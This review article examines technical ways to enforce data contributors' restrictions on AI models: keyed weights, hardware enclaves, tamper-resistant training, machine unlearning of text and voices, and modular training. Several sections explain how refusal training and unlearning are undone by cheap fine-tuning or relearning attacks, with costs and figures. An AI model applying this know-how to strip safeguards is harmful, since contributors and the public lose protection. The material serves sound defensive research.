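The proof rules out a guarantee based only on how much information a model contains. It doesn't show that every model relearns quickly, and removing information can still help. But to promise the novelist that her text will not come back, a developer would have to show what happens when people try to retrain the model, including after they rewrite the weights.

### Keyed models and hardware enclaves

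Some companies may prefer to control who can run a model at all. A keyed model works only for someone who has a secret key. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the owner picks a small set of important weights, saves their positions and values as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the copy it distributes. An authorised user puts the values back.

On a test with 100 image categories, the locked model was right 1.02 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Earlier locks tended to break when someone fine-tuned the model, and in the researchers' tests, models with such locks reached up to 87 percent accuracy without a key. Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting the owner's updates change only the key's weights, so the rest of the locked model stays the same and remains useless without the key.

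A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides the programs and data inside it from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. A company could send a studio the narrator's replica encrypted so that only the enclave could decrypt and run it. Wang and colleagues point out that the enclave no longer protects the model if a working copy gets out.

Neither method restricts what an authorised user can generate. Suppose a marketing agency pays for the narrator's replica and receives a key. The key restores the whole model, so the replica will read a political advertisement in her voice if the agency types one in. An enclave would also run this request, and would keep it private.

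An enclave can help enforce the narrator's rule if the company puts an output filter inside it with the model. Many enclaves can prove to a remote server which program they are running, so the company could release the decryption key only to an enclave running the unmodified filter. The filter would block the slur, and the enclave would prevent the studio from separating the filter from the model. This is close to the company hosting the model on the studio's computer, and the studio would not have weights it could freely fine-tune.

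The same arrangement could help if the narrator withdraws her voice. If the enclave has to request a new key every month, the company can stop issuing them. A permanent key like the one in Wang and colleagues' design would not allow this, since a customer who has already restored the weights can keep using them.

The need for special hardware is a practical obstacle, and *Open Technical Problems* predicts that hardware locking will be useful only in niche applications. It predicts the same for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a model on encrypted data without decrypting it. Existing homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, while many language models have billions.

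A compromise is to release most of the weights and protect a small part that the restriction depends on. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies this for language models. The protected part is frozen or encrypted, and users can fine-tune the rest normally. However, the security assumptions exclude anyone who removes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected part, on the grounds that this takes much more work than ordinary fine-tuning. The design may therefore suit a studio that follows the instructions, but it offers no guarantee against a campaign willing to do the extra work.

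### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters can reply that these defences are still useful even if an expert can get past them, because they may prevent accidents and casual misuse. Qi and colleagues accept that current defences may make restrictions harder to remove in some cases, even though they do not stop a determined person.

Deliberately removing a restriction has been inexpensive so far. *Open Technical Problems* notes that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The most resistant model discussed in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has about seven billion weights and withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The post estimates that running that many steps would cost about $200. The price is also falling. If computing costs fall only as fast as hardware improves, by a factor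 of about 1.4 a year, a restriction must cost about $27,000 to remove today in order to still cost $10,000 to remove in three years. If training methods also keep improving at their recent rate, it must cost roughly $700,000 to remove today.

The post also argues that lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier, because AI agents can help with the engineering. If one person pays and posts the result online, nobody else has to pay.

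Protection is also worth adding only up to a limit, because nobody will pay more to break a restriction than to get the same thing elsewhere. The post sets this limit at the cost of training a similar model from scratch. The limit is much lower for the narrator, because a campaign could clone her voice from a published audiobook using software without her restrictions. The novelist has even less to fear from deliberate attacks, since anyone who wants her text can buy the book. Her main concern is that a writing assistant will start reproducing her chapters after ordinary fine-tuning, so she would benefit from protection against accidents.

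The evidence for that kind of protection is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a defence called CRL reduced the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

They also tested two defences against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. This is similar to what might happen if a studio overlooked a few bad lines in a large set of dialogue. Adjusting the defences' settings to resist this attack helped, but unevenly. The best result cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but the same defence cut it only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version.

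So the reply is partly right about accidents, but the developer would have to test the defence on the particular model and the kind of data its customers use. The defence can also make the model worse, even for customers who never fine-tune it. A studio that wants to respect the narrator's restriction can more simply test the replica after fine-tuning, repeat the refusal training if slurs have come back, and keep the output filter on.

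## Removing contributed material by machine unlearning

Filters and refusals stop a model from producing a contributor's material but leave the material in the weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove it. Current methods can stop a model from reproducing a book's text, but ordinary fine-tuning often brings the text back. Voices are harder to remove, because a modern speech model can imitate people whose recordings were not in its training data.

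### What it means to forget

Researchers usually define forgetting by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million books, including twelve by the novelist. A second version of the model has forgotten her books if it behaves like one trained from scratch on the other 999,988. The books to remove are called the forget set, and the rest are called the retain set.

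Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the contributed material. Merchant and Levy (2026) point out in *Divergence Decoding* that training a single leading model takes millions of GPU-hours, so developers cannot repeat it for every request. Splitting the training data into parts in advance can reduce the computation needed. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights with a short round of further training. Someone then has to check how close the result is to a retrained model.

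Making a model forget data is different from stopping it from producing a particular output. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model trained from scratch on Creative Commons photographs. The training images included no copyrighted pictures of SpongeBob, but the model could still produce his features, probably by generalising from similar images. Exact unlearning could not have prevented this, because there were no copyrighted SpongeBob pictures to remove.

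The same paper tested a version of Llama 2 that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter novels. When asked indirectly, the model still used the word "Quaffle" and got the rules of Quidditch right, but attributed the sport to Terry Pratchett's Discworld. The paper concludes that researchers should focus on controlling outputs. Output controls suit a hosted service, but the novelist still has a reason to want her text removed from the weights of any model that others can copy.

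### Three unlearning methods

Most approximate methods fine-tune the model to do two things at once:

minimise L_forget + γ · L_retain

L_retain is usually the ordinary training error on the retain set, and γ sets how much it counts. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

**Gradient difference** reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Its L_forget is the average of ln P(text), where P(text) is the probability the model gives to the forbidden text. Minimising L_forget makes that text less likely.

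For example, suppose the model chooses between the novelist's next word, with a probability p of 0.9, and a single alternative that stands for all other words. The word's score relative to that alternative is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With a step size of 1, one step lowers the score by 1 − p, which is 0.1, and p falls to 0.89. Much later, when p is only 0.009, one step lowers the score by 0.991, and p falls to 0.0034. This step is almost ten times as large as the first, although the model has practically stopped using the word.

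This can ruin the model. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee note in *BLADE* (2026) that the retain term reduces the damage, but the model still gets worse over time. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), variants of this approach removed Harry Potter text, but the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to zero.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. Its loss is

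L_forget = −(2/β) · ln σ(−β · ln r)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, β controls how quickly the push fades, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The effect is to multiply each gradient-difference step by 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

With β = 1, the first step is the same as before, because r and the multiplier are both 1. When p has fallen from 0.9 to 0.009, r is 0.01 and the multiplier is about 0.02, so the next step lowers p only to 0.0088 instead of 0.0034. The smaller steps protect the model but can leave much of the text in place. In the Harry Potter test, one NPO variant scored 54.4 on verbatim memorisation, a measure of how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original. The paper's own method scored 5.3.

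**Representation misdirection (RMU)** changes the model's internal numbers instead of its word probabilities. For each token t of the forget set, it minimises

L_forget = ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the list of numbers the model computes at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the distance. Suppose h is (3, 1) and c·u is (−4, 3). A step of size 0.1 moves h a fifth of the way to the target, to (1.6, 1.4). Training achieves this by adjusting weights, and after enough steps the later layers receive meaningless numbers whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject. The later layers may still be able to use the knowledge if fine-tuning restores the numbers they expect.

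### What stays in the weights

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest why all three methods are easy to undo. They recorded the internal numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes on a forget set and found that most of the variation in these numbers lay along a few directions shared by many texts. Unlearning mainly changed these shared directions, and later fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change.

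They derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along a direction fine-tuning reverses after T steps:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

In this formula, σ² is the variation along that direction and c is a positive constant. If c·T is 3, fine-tuning reverses 95 percent of the change along a direction with σ² = 1, but only 3 percent of the change along one with σ² = 0.01. The formula relies on a linear approximation of training. Their experiments support the general pattern. In one, they steered unlearning away from different sets of directions, and the result lasted best when they avoided the most variable ones.

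How the developer releases the model also matters. BLADE does its unlearning in a LoRA adapter, a separate set of trained weights that is about 0.2 percent of the model's size for a model with seven billion weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as an advantage that developers can correct mistakes by switching the adapter off, which restores the original model. But if a developer released the adapter and the model as separate files, anyone could get the novelist's text back by deleting the adapter. She should ask the developer to merge the adapter into the model's weights before release.

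### How harmless data restores forgotten content

Developers call the return of unlearned material relearning, and it can happen without any of the original data. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a model that had memorised BBC news articles. Unlearning with NPO lowered the model's verbatim memorisation score from 58.40 to 2.53. The score rose to 57.27 after the model was fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to.

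*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment even closer to the novelist's case. Researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model reproduced the passage again.

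The obvious explanation is that text on the same topic reminds the model of what it forgot. Yoon and colleagues tested this using a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all of them, made it unlearn ten authors, and checked whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. These shared the topic but not the wording.
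- Questions asking for the full names of different authors. These shared the wording but not the topic.

They measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence and subtracting the result from 1. The first dataset scored 0.23 for similarity to the forgotten questions, and the second scored 0.45. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the second dataset restored the names within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the first restored none.

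This probably happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the wrong words. Every answer began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning could lower the probability of the whole answer by making this phrase unlikely. The probability of the name itself changed less. Fine-tuning on other authors made the phrase likely again, and the model then completed it with the name.

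Yoon and colleagues then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. With this varied forget set, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The model also forgot faster, so it lost less of its other knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing.

These results are convincing for facts in a fixed format but less conclusive for novels. In a separate Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much forgotten material as text about Harry did, which counts against the explanation that a shared topic causes the recovery. But the datasets in that test were about equally similar in wording to the forgotten material, at 0.18 to 0.19, so the test could not show that wording was the cause. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other novelists' work released memorised books,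 but their models had been trained to refuse rather than to unlearn.

A developer cannot prevent relearning by screening later training data for the novelist's name, characters or plots. The developer should build the forget set from many kinds of request, such as continuing a passage, filling in missing words or expanding a summary. Otherwise the model may learn to fail only at the kind of request used during unlearning.

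### Defences against relearning

Several newer methods try to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' method, ILU, adds a penalty during unlearning that is large when training on an ordinary dataset, such as maths problems, would change the model. ILU kept the verbatim score for the news articles at 0.00 after nearly every kind of fine-tuning they tried. It was less successful with facts. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, the model still scored 48.68 on questions about the articles, compared with 64.96 for a model unlearned with NPO.

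Xiao and colleagues developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which ignores the most shared directions when it calculates the unlearning loss. To test it, they made a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80 percent of the set, and asked about the other 20 percent. The fine-tuning did not teach the model those remaining facts, so if it answers correctly, it must have recovered them. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

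| Facts to forget | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | MCU combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Hazardous biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Hazardous biology | MCU combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of historical events | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Dates of historical events | MCU combination | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

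The combination lost at most 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. It includes two other techniques, and MCU is much less effective without them. Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered the relearned cybersecurity score only from 54.6 to 53.9.

Other 2026 defences also slow relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO answered 26 percent of questions correctly before relearning and 51 percent after three passes through the relearning data. After relearning from 60 examples, it scored 63 percent without the paper's defence and 36 percent with it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery after fine-tuning both on the forgotten material and on general instructions, although recovery rose when the fine-tuning data contained more of that material.

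*RepSelect* (2026) also tested an attack designed with knowledge of its defence. The attack recovered less than plain fine-tuning did, and the paper concludes that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage. One attack is not enough to support that conclusion, since a different one might work better. Outside testers have broken earlier tamper-resistant training defences that had done well in their developers' tests, which is a good reason to wait for independent results.

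Most of these tests check for short facts, but the novelist's rule concerns runs of 50 words. A model can fail a multiple-choice question and still continue a memorised page, so she should ask for a relearning test on her own text.

### Why a fair test needs a retrained model

A model that never saw the contributed material would still score above zero on tests for traces of it, because it can guess some answers and any two passages of English share common words. The unlearning method that leaves the least trace is therefore not necessarily the best.

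Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. On the test with invented authors, they combined three measures into a single score from 0 to 1: how useful the model remained, how low a probability it gave the forgotten answers, and how little its own answers overlapped with them. BLADE scored at least 0.80 when ten percent of the authors or fewer were to be forgotten. A model retrained without those invented authors should be the ideal, but it scored only 0.655 when one percent were removed. It still gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.166, and its own answers overlapped with them by 0.414. BLADE scored higher because it suppressed the answers more than retraining would, so its score is not evidence that it came closer to matching a retrained model.

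ILU's score of 0.00 for verbatim memorisation could also reveal that someone had removed the news articles. A normal continuation of an article would share at least a few words with the real one, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the model responds to these articles in an unusual way.

Suppressing too much can also make a model less useful. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis so that the bank can test decisions using only what people knew beforehand. If forecasters at the time would have put the chance of a recession at 20 percent, a model that has unlearned too much might put it much lower.

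Testers also need a retrained model for relearning tests, because fine-tuning on the novelist's first ten chapters will make even a model that was never trained on her books better at imitating her. Suppose that after this fine-tuning, the unlearned model reproduces 3,000 words from the later chapters and the retrained model reproduces 40. The difference of 2,960 words is good evidence of text that unlearning left behind. If both reproduced 40, the unlearning would have passed the test.

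Comparison with the retrained model also exposes tests that are too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same relearning attacks on unlearned models and on a retrained one. Attacks using one training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, and attacks using another ruined every model, so neither could show which unlearning method was better. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had destroyed their general abilities. Models that had stayed intact, such as one treated with RMU, regained about 27 percentage points.

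Researchers usually add the forget set in a short, separate round of fine-tuning, so they can produce a retrained reference by repeating that round without it. A developer could do the same for the novelist if it added her licensed books late in training, but the reference would still have learned from any pirated copies or long quotations in the earlier data. To cover those, the developer could first test the unlearning method on two much smaller models, one trained with her text and one without. This would be weaker evidence about the full-size model, because larger models tend to memorise more.

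### Unlearning while the model runs

Merchant and Levy avoid changing the large model at all. Their method, Divergence Decoding, runs two small models beside it. One small model has learned the forget set and the other has learned only the retain set. At each word, the system adjusts the large model's scores by the difference:

new score = large model's score + α × (score without the forget set − score with it)

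Suppose the large model scores the novelist's next word at 6 and the only alternative at 4, which gives her word a probability of 0.88. The small model with knowledge of her book scores her word at 5, and the one without it scores her word at 2. Both small models give the alternative the same score, so its score in the large model stays at 4. With α = 1.5, her word's new score is 6 + 1.5 × (2 − 5) = 1.5, and its probability falls to about 0.08.

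The method did much better than earlier ones on questions about invented authors but was less effective against verbatim memorisation, where simpler filters can work well. Merchant and Levy estimate that two small models with one billion weights each would add only about 3 percent to the computation of a model with 70 billion.

However, the large model still contains the book. Anyone who copies it without the small models gets the original behaviour back. The operator also has to keep a small model trained on the text it promised to remove, which could conflict with the novelist's rule that the developer delete its copies. Merchant and Levy can use distillation to transfer the adjusted behaviour into a single model's weights, which removes the need for the small models.

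### Forgetting a voice

Many speech models can now clone a voice from a three-second sample, even if the voice was not in their training data. Removing the narrator's recordings from that data does not remove this ability, so unlearning alone cannot enforce her right to withdraw her voice from these models.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* with VoiceBox, a speech model they trained on about 50,000 hours of recordings. They compared several methods of making it forget ten chosen speakers. They used a speaker-recognition model to score how similar the generated speech was to the sample voice, with higher scores meaning greater similarity.

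| Method | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word error rate for forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Exact retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Retraining the model from scratch without a speaker's recordings, which would be the ideal way to remove a book, barely changed how well it could copy the speaker's voice. A company could truthfully say that its model was never trained on a narrator's recordings and still use it to clone her voice from a published audiobook. To protect her, the model has to be worse at copying her voice than a model that was never trained on her recordings.

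Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) does this by replacing her voice with random ones. The original model, called the teacher, generates speech from text without a voice sample, so the voice is arbitrary. A copy of the model is then trained to produce that speech even when given a sample of a speaker it should forget, and to imitate other speakers normally. Kim and colleagues use random voices because a consistent disguise, such as a raised pitch, would be easy to reverse.

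The similarity of 0.169 is about what the researchers measured between recordings of different people. Human listeners' average rating for similarity to the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. Listeners rated the model's speech quality after unlearning slightly lower than the original model's when it was given a forgotten speaker's sample, but almost the same for other speakers. TGU also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

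Forgetting many voices may be harder. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) adapted TGU and developed related methods for another speech model, StyleTTS2. The paper measured how well similarity scores separated forgotten speakers from the rest, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Its most effective method reached 0.95 with one forgotten speaker, but the word error rate for that speaker's samples rose from 2.7 to 7.9 percent. With 100 forgotten speakers, the best separation was 0.64.

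Even when a sample no longer produced its own speaker's voice, the output often resembled another forgotten speaker. The narrator's withdrawal might therefore work well at first but become less reliable as other people withdraw. A company should repeat her test after each new group of withdrawals.

### Steering a voice at run time

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, take a different approach with TruS, which changes the model's internal numbers while it generates speech and leaves the weights alone. TruS first averages the numbers that the model computes for 30 other speakers. It then subtracts this average from the numbers for the withdrawn speaker, and the difference gives a direction S that represents what is distinctive about her. During generation, TruS replaces the model's numbers X with

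X − α(X · S)S

where X · S measures how far X points in her direction, S has length 1 and α is 1.2. For example, if X is (5, 2) and S is (1, 0), the result is (−1, 2). The first number, which carries her identity, changes sign, while the second stays the same. TruS does this only in the layers and at the steps where she differs most from the average.

TruS, applied to the speech model F5-TTS, reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for speakers outside it. The word error rate fell slightly for the first group, from 3.36 to 3.25 percent, but rose from 2.03 to 3.26 percent for the second. In a separate test, the speech kept nearly all of its emotional tone.

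TruS needs no training and only one recording of the withdrawn speaker, so an operator could apply it on the day the narrator asks. But it removes only part of the resemblance, and Lee and colleagues did not report whether listeners could still recognise the speakers. The similarity of 0.477 is not directly comparable with TGU's 0.169 because the two studies used different speech and speaker-recognition models.

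Lee and colleagues also tested TGU on F5-TTS, where it needed 430 hours of training on two processors, reduced similarity only to 0.510 and made the model worse at imitating other speakers. So TGU's success on VoiceBox may not carry over to other models. Kim and colleagues' result of 0.186 contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that TGU cannot handle speakers outside the training data, but TGU does need another round of training for each new request.

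TruS leaves other speakers' output unchanged only if the service turns it on at the right times. In Lertpetchpun and colleagues' tests, a simple filter for recognising forgotten speakers from their samples also replaced many other people's voices, and average similarity for the speakers it was meant to leave alone fell from 0.87 to 0.63. TruS would have the same problem if a customer uploaded the narrator's voice under another name.

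Only TGU could survive redeployment, because it changes the model's weights. TruS is code that runs with the model, so someone who copies the weights and runs them without that code can clone the narrator again. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested whether the voice comes back after fine-tuning, and the second group leave such recovery attacks to future work. Results from language models suggest that a few recordings of the narrator could be enough to bring it back.

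### What the two contributors can ask for

Unlearning suits the novelist's restriction better, because it concerns a text that the developer can put in a forget set. She also wants to remove less than many researchers aim to. *SAUL* (2026) reduced a model's verbatim score for Harry Potter to 0.00, but also reduced its score on questions about the books to 0.77 out of 100. That model would be of little use to a reader who wanted to discuss the plot. She could ask the developer to put reviews, summaries and discussions of her books in the retain set, so that unlearning targets only the wording.

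The developer needs the contributor's text to carry out and test the unlearning, so it should delete its copies only afterwards.

To withdraw fully, the narrator could ask the company to apply TruS or a similar control to the hosted service immediately, and to apply a method like TGU before it releases any new version of the weights. If the company built a separate replica for her, it should delete that too.

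Unlearning does not fit her ban on slurs, because the ban forbids a combination, her replica saying certain words. If she never recorded a slur, the forget set (the data to be unlearned) is empty. The company has then already met the usual standard for unlearning, although the replica can still say every word on her list.

The company could generate slurs in her voice as a forget set and train the replica to produce silence instead. But it would have to make the recordings she prohibited, and she might reasonably refuse. This method would also amount to training the replica to refuse, and later fine-tuning could weaken that refusal.

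## Keeping contributed data separate from the shared model

Unlearning is hard because training spreads a contributor's material across weights that the model also needs for other tasks. A developer can avoid this by keeping the material out of those weights. It can leave the material out of training, confine it to a part of the model that the developer can later retrain or remove, or store it in a database that the model reads from while it runs. Each of these makes withdrawal easier, but only while the developer controls every copy of the part that holds the material.

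### Leaving the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested exclusion by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The strong filter removed every flagged document. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final training stage and restored almost half. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

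The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the removed subject, but just as well on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either.

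However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

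O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The novelist's wording is that kind of precise knowledge. The narrator's ban on slurs is closer to a restriction on a tendency, and filtering would not help her anyway, because the replica can say slurs that were not in its training data.

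O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle to find good training data, which is one reason filtering resists deliberate fine-tuning. They note that the datasets they drew on for biology and other hazards, together with the accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to create. This obstacle may not apply to the novelist, because anyone with a copy of her book can restore its text by fine-tuning on it. Excluding the book from training would therefore mainly protect her from accidental copying.

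Excluding her books also goes further than she asked, since she agreed to let the developer train on them. If she changes her mind before training starts, the developer can look for pirated copies and long quotations by searching for runs of words that match her books. The runs should be short, because a badly scanned copy with an error every 30 words contains no intact run of 50.

Deleting every document that quotes her would remove many useful reviews. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a more precise method that filters individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted words as context but isn't trained to predict them. A developer could do this for the quotations in a review and train on the rest.

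Rathi and Radford tested their method on medical knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched one trained on unfiltered data with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. The researchers did not test whether the method prevents a model from memorising a particular book.

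### Retraining only part of the system

Exclusion is final, so it does not suit a contributor who agrees now but may withdraw later. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make later withdrawal cheaper. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each contributor's data in only one of them.
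2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When the system runs, it combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. When a contributor withdraws, the developer goes back to the copy saved before her slice and retrains that one model from there without her data.

This is exact unlearning, because none of the remaining weights were trained on her data. If the developer knows that some contributors are likely to withdraw, it can put their data in the last slices, so that little training has to be repeated.

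The savings shrink as more people withdraw. With 20 shards, a single withdrawal affects one model, but 20 withdrawals spread at random would affect about 13. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only when the number of requests was less than three times the number of shards.

Splitting the data also makes each model worse, because it learns from less. With 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA handled eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it handled 39 withdrawals only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data cut the accuracy loss to about two points. A language model developer could likewise train a shared model on unrestricted text and use the contributors' material only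 in small additions to it.

### Confining material to removable weights

Several newer methods train a single model but reserve some of its weights for restricted material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology articles in a small model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside about 2 to 3 percent of the units for biology. For articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

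The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to its original level, the same as a model trained with strict filtering. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million. The method made training about 5 percent less efficient.

Reserved weights also help when some restricted material has no label. Once labelled examples have specialised these weights, similar unlabelled text mostly updates the same weights. Shilov and colleagues trained another model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. This could help with pirated copies of the novelist's books that the developer has missed, though nobody has shown that it works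 for one author's wording.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules, one for each subject. One training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language did about as well as five separate runs on filtered data. This held in models with 50 million to five billion weights.

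However, Roland and colleagues also let some of the restricted data update the shared weights. In their test with these four subjects, this happened about half the time. Removing the module made the model perform like one trained on filtered data, but the restricted text had still changed the shared weights. A contract that requires the developer to remove everything learned from the novelist's books would rule out such updates.

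A simpler alternative they tested would satisfy such a contract. The developer trains the shared model without any restricted data, freezes it, and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. This did about as well when only one adapter was active, but performance generally fell when several were active together.

These methods require the developer to plan for withdrawal before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge out of models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains the router to send them text on the restricted subject, and then deletes those experts. A light round of RMU removes some of the restricted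 knowledge that remains.

The table shows how one model, Qwen3.5, scored on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology at each stage. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Stage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% |
| After deleting the added experts | 62.9% |
| After RMU as well | 32.4% |
| After later fine-tuning with the experts attached, then deleting them again | 42.8% |
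| After later fine-tuning of the model without the experts | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8 percent figure, which compares well with 78.3 percent for a model treated with RMU alone and then fine-tuned. But a game studio that downloads the released model can only fine-tune it without the deleted experts, so the relevant figure for the studio is 63.0 percent, almost exactly the score before RMU. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU and left only the benefit of deleting the experts. A second model showed the same pattern, while a third kept more of the improvement. Much of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the shared weights, which is a good reason to separate a contributor's material before training if possible.

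### How FlexOlmo works

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners contribute without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how it works:

1. The institute trains a model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The new expert starts as a copy of the public expert.
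3. The owner trains only the new expert and its row in the router on its own data. Everything else stays frozen, so experts trained in different places all learn to work with the same public model.
4. The owner sends back the trained expert and router row.
5. The institute puts all the experts side by side and stacks their rows into one router, with no further training on anyone's private data.

A router row is a list of numbers that starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. For each token, the router multiplies the row by the model's current numbers to get a score, which is high when the text resembles the owner's data. The model runs the four experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score.

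Suppose only two experts are available for a sentence from a story, and the public expert scores 2 while a publisher's fiction expert scores 3. The publisher's expert gets a weight of e³/(e² + e³), or 73 percent, and the public expert gets 27 percent. The operator can remove the publisher's contribution without retraining by deleting its expert and its router row, which raises the public expert's weight to 100 percent.

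Shi and colleagues tested a model with seven such experts. They simulated the owners' data with existing collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
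| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

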